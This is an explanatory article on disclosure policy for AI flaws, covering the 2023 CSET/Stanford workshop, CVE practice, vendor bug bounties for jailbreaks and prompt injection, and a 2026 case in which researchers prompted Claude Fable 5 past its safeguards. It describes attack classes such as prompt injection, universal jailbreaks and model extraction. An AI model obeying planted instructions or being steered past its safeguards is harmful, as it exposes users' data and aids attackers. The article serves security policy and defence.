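# Disclosure and information sharing about vulnerabilities in deployed AI systems

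## What did the 2023 report find was stopping people from sharing information about AI vulnerabilities?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security weakness in a product to the people who can fix it and, later, to the people who use it. The practice is decades old and fairly settled for ordinary software, but new for AI systems. In April 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center published a workshop report, partly to explain why people who had information about weaknesses in AI shared so little of it with the people who needed it.

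A flaw in an AI system is any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, with or without an attacker. An AI vulnerability is a narrower term for a condition in the model, or in the parts around it, that lets someone violate a security policy. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The best-known flaws in chatbots are jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, and sometimes across models. In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the AI system reads it and follows the attacker instead of the user.

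### How ordinary software flaws get reported

A researcher who finds a bug in a company's mail server is expected to tell the maker privately and allow some time for a repair before the public hears about it. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Many companies publish a channel and a set of rules for such reports, called a vulnerability disclosure programme. A bug bounty is a programme that also pays for valid reports. A company may add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith and within its rules. Whoever receives the reports has to do triage, the first sorting by validity and severity.

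If the maker does not answer, or if many products contain the same faulty code, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, a third party that passes the report to every affected maker and arranges publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is one such coordinator. In CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, a finder discovers the flaw, a reporter (often the same person) notifies the vendor, the vendor prepares a patch, and a deployer (whoever runs the product) has to install it.

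CERT/CC staff check each report they receive and decide whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or time is short. If they accept a report, they contact the vendor and set an embargo, a period in which the flaw stays secret, typically 45 days from the first attempt at contact. The vendor and CERT/CC work on the patch and, where they can, share it privately with "downstream" vendors whose products the flaw also affects. Before publication, the flaw gets a public reference number called a CVE identifier. The vendor and the reporter see a draft of the notice a week or two before it is published. The advisories come out on the agreed day, and the flaw then enters the public CVE list and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

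The deadline puts pressure on the vendor. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw after 45 days whether or not a patch exists, though it may publish sooner if the flaw is being actively attacked, or later if the flaw is in a technical standard. CERT/CC says that, in its experience, when nobody discloses a flaw responsibly, finders often feel they must publish it themselves to make the vendor act. Views on how long an embargo should last are changing. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the AI company Anthropic's window for bugs it reports in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027, because a bug that one AI model can find will probably be found by another.

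A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier only names a flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers so that everyone discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. But having an identifier matters a great deal, as Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists only flaws that have one. US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually read "known" as "in the NVD". Commercial scanning tools also tend to work by matching software versions to CVE identifiers. As a result, the people responsible for fixing flaws are likely to miss those without an identifier.

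A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states at the outset that CVSS does not measure risk. A flaw rated 9.8 is not urgent if nobody runs the affected program. The NVD's staff used to try to score every entry. After submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, dropped that goal in April 2026 and now puts entries that meet its priority criteria first.

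Whether AI fits into this process was an open question well before the workshop. An appendix to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists questions about whom to notify of an "AI 0-day" (a flaw not yet public), how much notice to give, what would count as a patch, and whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable, in which case telling the maker privately might be pointless. Two years later, Spring and colleagues worked through a thought experiment in which machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Coding errors in machine-learning libraries already got them like any other bug, but weaknesses in a learning algorithm itself were harder to handle. Security teams had very little recent practice with flaws at that level of abstraction; the last one in ordinary computing was probably the 2008 attack on MD5, an algorithm for fingerprinting data. Spring and colleagues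 also saw no clear line of communication between the academics who knew about such weaknesses and the people who ran the systems. Dempsey and Grotto wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a working paper of November 2021, that too many organisations adopting AI were oblivious to its vulnerabilities.

### The workshop and its four differences

Spring and Dempsey were among the five organisers of the workshop, which CSET and a Stanford programme on technology and governance convened in July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) presents the results. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The participants were security staff and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points) from industry, academics who study adversarial machine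 learning, lawyers, and government officials. Seventeen people signed the report, including employees of Microsoft, Nvidia and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The acknowledgements thank participants from OpenAI, Meta and Harvard. Some participants therefore came from companies that would later have to receive vulnerability reports.

Musser and colleagues used CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". They applied it to whole AI systems, including sensors, hardware and preprocessing software as well as the trained model. They argued that vulnerabilities in AI systems differ from traditional software vulnerabilities in four ways.

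A weakness in a model arises from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict it before training the model. Afterwards, they cannot easily test the full range of inputs that users might supply.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. Security teams distinguish a fix, which removes a flaw, from a mitigation, which only makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Fixing a model may require retraining it, which can be expensive, can lower performance on benign inputs, and rarely comes with a guarantee against new weaknesses. Some flaws may have no feasible repair. Flaws in the parts of the system around the model can be easier to address, sometimes with an input filter. Musser and colleagues expected owners to leave more systems running with known flaws, though they noted that administrators already do this with ordinary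 software.

An attack or defence that works on one version of a model may fail on another. Some organisations constantly update a model with new data, and others run slightly different versions of it on many devices.

Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Someone who wears sunglasses to confuse a face-recognition camera has degraded the system's performance on purpose, but few people would call that an attack. CVE practice generally leaves the decision to the product's owner. With AI, though, one company may own the base model and another the fine-tuned version (a copy trained further for a particular use), so it is hard to say who should decide.

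An earlier CSET brief on vulnerability disclosure also listed four differences, overlapping with the workshop's list on patching and on models that vary from user to user. But CSET also judged that attacks on machine learning were brittle, often failed and mattered more as warnings than as practical threats. It concluded that disclosures should inform users and security managers as well as vendors, because more of the burden falls on users if vendors cannot properly repair their models. The workshop did not adopt this conclusion as a recommendation.

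### Where the information stopped

One reason the workshop gave for the shortage of information was that little was known about real attacks. Most knowledge of AI vulnerabilities came from academic research, cybersecurity companies and firms' internal red teams. MITRE's public list of attack cases, part of its ATLAS project, held 15 in September 2022. Musser and colleagues judged that only one resembled a real-world attack of a type that researchers study. In that case, users corrupted the chatbot Tay by feeding it bad material to learn from. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had four entries labelled as deliberate acts. One was clearly malicious tampering with data, while another concerned blockchain security and had nothing to do with AI.

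No one systematically tracked models, datasets and their weaknesses, so no one could say how widespread vulnerable systems were. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model on the CVE list, the main public register of vulnerabilities, which had held about 140,000 entries two years earlier. The entry concerned a Proofpoint email security product. An attacker could get past its spam filter by first extracting a working copy of the model. The comparison is a little unfair, because bugs in machine-learning software, as opposed to the models themselves, did have CVE numbers, and under current rules the type of technology alone cannot determine whether a flaw gets one.

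An organisation might also fail to notice an attack. Detecting some kinds of attack takes machine-learning expertise, or at least familiarity with the patterns that indicate them, and many security teams had neither.

People seldom shared what they did notice with peer organisations, other companies in the supply chain, users, or government and civil society. Several participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges of information would help them, but that no networks existed for this. They attributed the lack of networks to "bureaucratic, policy, and cultural barriers", which the main text does not break down further. Musser and colleagues predicted that under these conditions the problem would stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded.

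The evidence for these findings is mostly testimony from people well placed to know, plus the two or three counts. Fifteen cases and one CVE entry are what one would expect whether companies were hiding attacks or had few to hide. Musser and colleagues believed that the ATLAS list was a severe undercount, but they had no figure for the missing cases and said that the size of the threat was hard to assess.

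The report gives only thin support for three more specific barriers that people often attribute to it: missing norms, fear of attention and the lack of a coordinator. On the first two, the main text says little more than that organisations may lack the capability, "and perhaps the incentive", to identify and disclose attacks. The argument is in endnote 18. Several participants felt that AI vulnerabilities draw more attention than many ordinary ones, which gives a company a strong reason to keep quiet. Where no norms about disclosure exist, a company may also prefer not to learn of its flaws. The note also says that the issue is not unique to AI and that norms for other kinds of vulnerability gradually emerged. According to endnote 20, worry about public attention probably kept cases out of ATLAS.

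Musser and colleagues found that there was no "specialized, trusted forum" for sharing information about incidents on a protected basis. Such a forum would let organisations that had seen attacks discuss them in confidence, whereas a coordinator carries a report from its finder to the affected makers and then publishes it. They did not say that a coordinator was missing. Endnote 19 lists the general channels that already existed: advisories from national response teams in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, CERT/CC's own notes, bulletins from companies' product security teams, and plain publication. Spring worked in the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon at the time of the workshop, so the organisers can hardly have overlooked CERT/CC.

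### What the participants asked for, and what they declined to ask for

Because there was no forum for sharing information, Musser and colleagues recommended that organisations deploying AI pursue arrangements for doing so, from regular informal meetings of the main companies to a formal repository or a new organisation (Recommendation 2.1). They did not think the AI Incident Database could fill this role because it relies on public reports and mostly covers failures and misuse, while a company that has just seen a new attack needs a more private place to describe it.

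Under Recommendation 2.2, deployers should build security into every stage of development, for technical as well as cultural reasons. Many machine-learning libraries favour speed and small performance gains over security by default. Most of them, for example, prepare images in a way that leaves a model open to manipulation. Safer functions are available, but switching to them after training is difficult because a model trained on images prepared one way works poorly on images prepared another way unless it is substantially retrained.

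Recommendation 2.3 covers transparency in high-risk systems, which automate or influence decisions on matters such as housing, credit, jobs or health care. At a minimum, people should generally know when such a system is used in decisions about them. Many participants also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, such as those between security and performance. Participants disagreed about how much more to disclose, and many insisted that transparency should not mean publishing the existence of every vulnerability. They also reached no consensus on whether a flaw that nobody can fully patch calls for more secrecy or less.

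The 2023 report does not propose a separate process for AI flaws. It says that CVE identifiers, CVSS and coordinated disclosure are probably broad enough for many types of AI vulnerability, provided that security practitioners and machine-learning engineers work together to apply them. This is hard to reconcile with the report's doubts about what counts as a vulnerability, because the existing process begins by deciding that. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) instead proposes a dedicated procedure, with adjudication to settle which reports are valid. The procedure would cover any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design, which includes much more than security problems.

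They also advised against a new anti-hacking law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies largely to "unauthorized access", which many attacks on AI don't involve. In 2018, researchers showed that a few pieces of tape could make a vision system like those used in self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Someone who did that on a real street would not have broken into a computer, but a prosecutor could probably charge them with endangerment, and wire fraud could cover many attacks that cost victims money. A new offence of "AI hacking" might cover too much. People had already argued for years over whether the existing act applied to good-faith security researchers, and many organisations had reduced the legal risk to those researchers by running disclosure programmes that authorise outside testing.

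CSET says a majority of workshop participants endorsed the recommendations, though individual authors did not necessarily endorse every one. The recommendations came from a single workshop, held four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The report's examples are spam filters, face recognition and road signs. ChatGPT appears only in an endnote, where Musser and colleagues note that users quickly began collaborating on prompts that made the model ignore its safety guidelines, and that such attacks may look nothing like the sophisticated methods researchers had been studying. The workshop had described a field in which most knowledge of flaws came from specialists, but members of the public were also finding flaws by the time the report appeared.

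## Which flaws will AI companies accept reports of, and what do they offer in return?

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) counts how many of 264 AI vendors, from OpenAI and Google to makers of data-science tools, accept reports of AI flaws. The researchers drew the vendors from lists of AI products that the market research firm Gartner publishes in nine categories. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site for a disclosure policy, then recorded which AI flaws the policies accepted or refused.

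The study found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, not even a security email address. Another 21 gave only a contact address, about 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 40% ran a bounty. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that build models did better than the rest. About half mentioned AI flaws or products, and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

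The table shows how many times the policies accepted or refused some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
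| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that vendors accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They mostly refuse reports about what the model said. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought the existing disclosure process was probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and that looks right for the top half of the table.

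Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors state which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage these reports. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI to an existing list, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, exclude AI flaws from their bounties but accept reports of them through a separate, unpaid channel. The 115 "silent" vendors accept reports under policies that do not mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no reporting channel plus seven that refuse AI reports or exclude their AI products. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

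Of the 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price list for them as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most conventional bugs of similar severity, and four paid less.

The data end in August 2025, and several of the largest developers have changed their terms since then. Details of private programmes were also unavailable to the study.

### What the largest developers accept

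OpenAI has separate programmes for security bugs, for harmful behaviour by its products, and for jailbreaks about biology. The security programme pays the most. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). It now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, for an exceptional one.

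The second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 for flaws that could cause real harm without meeting the usual definition of a security vulnerability. Its terms deal mostly with agents, AI products that browse the web or take actions for a user (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection qualifies if the planted text makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak that person's data at least 50% of the time. The threshold addresses a common complaint that AI flaws are hard to reproduce. Five vendors in the Edinburgh study excluded AI flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. The programme also covers leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, put the top reward for flaws in agents at $7,500.

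OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

OpenAI pays vetted applicants for jailbreaks. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched its first biology bounty, which offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got a model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. That is more than the base reward for an ordinary critical security bug, but applicants must be selected and sign a confidentiality agreement.

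Anthropic was early in paying for jailbreaks. When it began testing a bounty in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In a later round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), invited researchers could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past the company's classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests to a model and the model's answers. These classifiers guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A successor programme, also by invitation, opened on 22 May 2025 to test the defences of Claude Opus 4.

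Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The policy Anthropic posted in May 2026 lets people report these to a separate email address.

Anthropic's most open channel for jailbreaks came out of a dispute with the US government. On 9 June 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, with heavy safeguards on the use of that ability. Amazon researchers then prompted it past those safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities for them. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

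Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes output that appeared useful for cyberattacks. It says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says that weaker models, including a rival's, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed only routine defensive work.

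When access returned, Anthropic opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but its terms are unusually loose, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The biological risk is hardly smaller than the cyber risk, so they think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

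Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. These programmes concentrate on problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. The Edinburgh study still classes Google and Meta as active supporters, because a company can welcome many kinds of AI report while refusing those about model content.

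Google points users to the reporting buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that users can click thumbs-down and label an answer as unsafe, but they receive no acknowledgement and cannot describe how they obtained the answer. A second form, for unlawful content, warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

xAI's bounty sends model problems to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper says he wrote to it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By his account he received only an automated reply.

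Besides the email address, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic mentions no payment for reports sent through either the form or the email address.

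### The case for refusing jailbreaks, and the reply

Companies give two main reasons for the exclusion. The first is that a jailbreak, in the words of Google's policy, only "impacts a user's own session". The user gets what they asked for and no other customer loses data, whereas a prompt injection harms the person whose assistant the attacker has hijacked. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two in the table. It is a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but a poor reason to ignore one that produces weapons instructions, because the people at risk are outside the session. The biology bounties suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic recognize this.

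The other reason is that nobody can fix a jailbreak the way engineers fix a bug. According to Piao and colleagues, OpenAI told researchers that model safety problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google says in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Companies normally pay bounties for flaws they can fix, and on this view they learn little from a report of one more jailbreak.

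Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If so, a single report is useful even if the model can still be broken in other ways. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Within about two and a half weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But that figure covers only the one technique, and the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

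The companies are right that they cannot repair the general weakness, but a company that can mitigate a particular jailbreak within weeks still has a use for a report of it. The exclusion does protect staff time. In research by one of the two authors, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and a programme that paid for each of them would be expensive to run.

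### Who decides how serious a flaw is

The company that receives a report normally decides how severe the flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often use unpublished criteria, that these criteria vary between companies, and that a firm that advertises its resistance to attack has a motive to understate the severity of findings. Gleave writes that companies dispute severity and set their own timetable for fixes even with FAR.AI, which has contacts inside many of them. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have submitted findings themselves, so they have experience of the process but also a stake in it. Some disagreements become public, as when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt soon after its launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company said this was not a real jailbreak.

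After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which Anthropic published as an early draft, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
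- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational.

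Capability gain therefore strongly affects the rating, and it depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have rated as serious, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. CVSS scores for ordinary software don't cover this kind of risk.

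The approach is sensible, but parts of it are open to dispute. Someone has to choose which rival models and tools make up the baseline, and Anthropic's defence in June rested on that comparison. A finder can also raise the severity of a finding by publishing it, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score. Anthropic still reviews reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework but also want an appeal to an independent expert, with published figures on how often a company's leadership overrules the expert.

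### Liability and safe harbour

Companies may have a legal reason to leave a report unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A similar worry came up at the 2023 workshop. As evidence that liability matters to developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report because of them. xAI's silence could equally come from a small safety team or a neglected inbox.

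Testing whether a model will produce dangerous output usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so even a good-faith researcher can lose an account or, in theory, be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make a legal commitment not to sue good-faith researchers and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts.

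Developers have been readier to promise researchers legal protection than to protect their accounts. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not. Anthropic's policy of May 2026 is typical. The company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but it alone decides whether someone acted in good faith, and the safe-harbour clause does not mention accounts. The rules are also written for bugs in infrastructure and code, so a person who sends a jailbreak to the separate email address cannot be sure that the promise applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain of this gap.

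HackerOne now records a safe harbour for AI research separately from its standard one. Its May 2026 entry for Anthropic's older unpaid programme, which had just closed to new reports, listed the standard protection but had a blank AI field (Anthropic, 2026). A blank field is weak evidence, but researchers could not assume the AI protection applied.

### Whether anyone can handle the reports

A reporting channel is of little use if nobody is ready to deal with the reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute considered this in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. They thought the new OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they warned, as Professional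 Security reported, that a company without the right processes might not handle reports properly. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic planned to have a team watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, which most of the 264 vendors in the Edinburgh study could not afford.

The work has also grown because AI models now write bug reports, including plausible ones about bugs that do not exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to submit badly researched ones. Other programmes have tightened their rules. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration of every flaw and may close AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical. OpenAI's new bonuses reward high-quality reports, giving researchers a reason to include a reliable demonstration.

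These filters work better for software bugs than for jailbreaks. An engineer can run a demonstration of a bug and see whether the program breaks. But if a jailbreak report contains what looks like a recipe for a pathogen, the company needs a biologist to say whether it would work, and a convincing but useless recipe takes as long to check as a dangerous one.

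## When should a flaw that cannot be fully fixed be made public?

An embargo on an ordinary software bug makes sense because it ends when the bug is patched. When a flaw cannot be fully fixed, it is less clear what an embargo achieves. Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about this, and Musser and colleagues described the dispute in two endnotes.

One workshop participant suggested that unpatchable flaws might call for more secrecy, because publishing them makes exploitation more likely. Another thought users should hear about the inherent weaknesses of the systems they rely on, in time to protect themselves. On this view, an embargo benefits society mainly by giving makers a reason to produce a good patch, so the case for it weakens when no patch is coming. Participants agreed that AI would strain parts of the disclosure process but did not agree on how to change it.

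### Patching, remediation and mitigation

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "unpatchable". Remediation removes a flaw, either by patching the system or by switching it off for good, while mitigation leaves the flaw in place. Musser and colleagues noted that machine-learning engineers do not generally make these distinctions, and that the lack of a shared vocabulary may cause misunderstandings. "Patch" is also hard to define for a model. It usually means retraining the model until the flaw is gone, but researchers have shown that, for some flaws, a model can meet a formal definition of "patched" and still have the flaw.

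A flaw that cannot be patched may still be mitigated, and the case for keeping it secret depends largely on who can mitigate it.

Sometimes only the developer can mitigate a flaw. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, nobody could exploit the reported jailbreak on it, and the model returned with a new classifier to mitigate the problem. Users could have done nothing useful with the details in the meantime. A short embargo is easy to defend in this case because it ends once the developer has built the classifier.

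Prompt injection is different because users can act without waiting for the developer. A company that has given an AI assistant access to its email can withdraw that access, or require a person to approve each message the assistant sends, but only if it knows about the problem. The argument for telling users is strongest here, and a long embargo mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions. The people at risk cannot protect themselves by reading about it, and the working prompt is useful mainly to attackers. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, so there may never be a safe date for publishing the prompt. But disclosing that a model's safeguards have failed is much less dangerous than publishing the prompt that defeats them, and customers and governments can use that information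 without seeing the prompt. The two workshop participants were probably thinking of different information.

Secrecy also loses value if other people are likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic gave this reason for shortening its deadlines for bugs in other companies' software. The same reasoning should apply at least as well to jailbreaks that combine simple public techniques.

### What two earlier reports achieved

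A mitigation can be enough to justify ending an embargo. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an outsider could recover the final layer of some commercial models by sending queries through the interface paying customers use. They told the affected companies first, and published the full method after OpenAI and Google had changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

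*Bad Characters* (2021), by Nicholas Boucher and colleagues, describes how invisible or lookalike characters can make a translation system or a filter for abusive language badly misread text that looks normal to a person. Developers could have blocked much of this by cleaning the text before the model received it, but the researchers' report drew little response. Private notice gives a company time to act but does not force it to, and if the company does nothing, the finder's main means of pressure is a publication date.

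iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, reports a similar complaint. A researcher says that a jailbreak still works on Anthropic's chatbots and that the company does not answer emails about it. The researcher and people from Carnegie Mellon's CERT division had described several such techniques in July. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may see the matter differently.

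### Listing the flaw in the model's documentation

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that developers should publish the flaws they cannot fix. The developer starts with the model card, a document that describes a model and its uses, and adds an "intent" and a "scope". The intent describes what the system is for and how well it should perform. The scope lists its limits and known problems, including flaws that nobody can correct and flaws that may take years to correct. In one sample entry, the developer of a malware detector warns that attackers can get past it by packing a program (compressing or disguising its code), and says it has no plans to build mitigations.

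A report then goes through up to three steps:

1. In triage, the developer checks that the submitted inputs and outputs support the claim.
2. In review, the developer decides whether the flaw is within the scope and violates the intent. It can also reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.
3. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data from the developer that the finder may not see.

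The statistical test is needed because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Suppose the developer promises in the malware detector's card that the detector will miss no more than one malicious file in ten. A report of a single missed file does not show a violation, but a fair sample in which the detector misses three files in ten does, and a reliable method of getting any file past it might too. The developer keeps accepted reports in its test set to check whether later versions have the same flaw.

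This approach matches the users' position in the workshop's dispute, and it suits a buyer of malware detectors, who can add a second defence. It works less well for jailbreaks. A developer could list jailbreaks as a known limitation and then reject every report of one as out of scope, much as several large companies already do. Cattell and colleagues included two safeguards against this. If many people use a model for something its model card does not mention, that use comes into scope. The panel can also decide that an out-of-scope problem deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. But a developer must first agree to the panel, and the proposal does not set an embargo length, though it cites the example of a group that gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing the "divergence attack", a way of making ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data.

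Organisers tried the procedure in August 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants got a model card and prepared their evidence with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The organisers paid for well-supported reports that the model had violated its card. One organiser later wrote in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that hackers and the data scientists who reviewed their reports had trouble understanding each other at first, but that the feedback after that was overwhelmingly positive.

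The model card caused more trouble. No standard existed for writing one, and the tests behind its promises had gaps, for instance on malicious code and copyright. The organiser's main conclusion was that the process does not scale. A valid report might require the developer to correct a test or rewrite the card without changing the model, and companies could not easily work out the right response by hand for every report. This first-person account is by someone who wanted the idea to work, which makes its negative finding more credible. It does not cover how long to keep a serious flaw secret.

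### Sixty days, with exceptions

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* on 27 August 2026. When it finds a new security vulnerability in a public system, it generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. This limit is longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days and shorter than the 90 days in the ChatGPT case. Transluce will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may affect other AI systems, Transluce may warn their developers too.

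The other category, behavioural flaws, includes flattery of users, manipulation, and poor responses to people in mental distress. Transluce decides case by case whether to give notice of these. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would help or harm the public. If a chatbot responds badly to suicidal users, publishing the flaw could help people choose a safer product and would give attackers very little, so an embargo would mainly protect the developer's sales.

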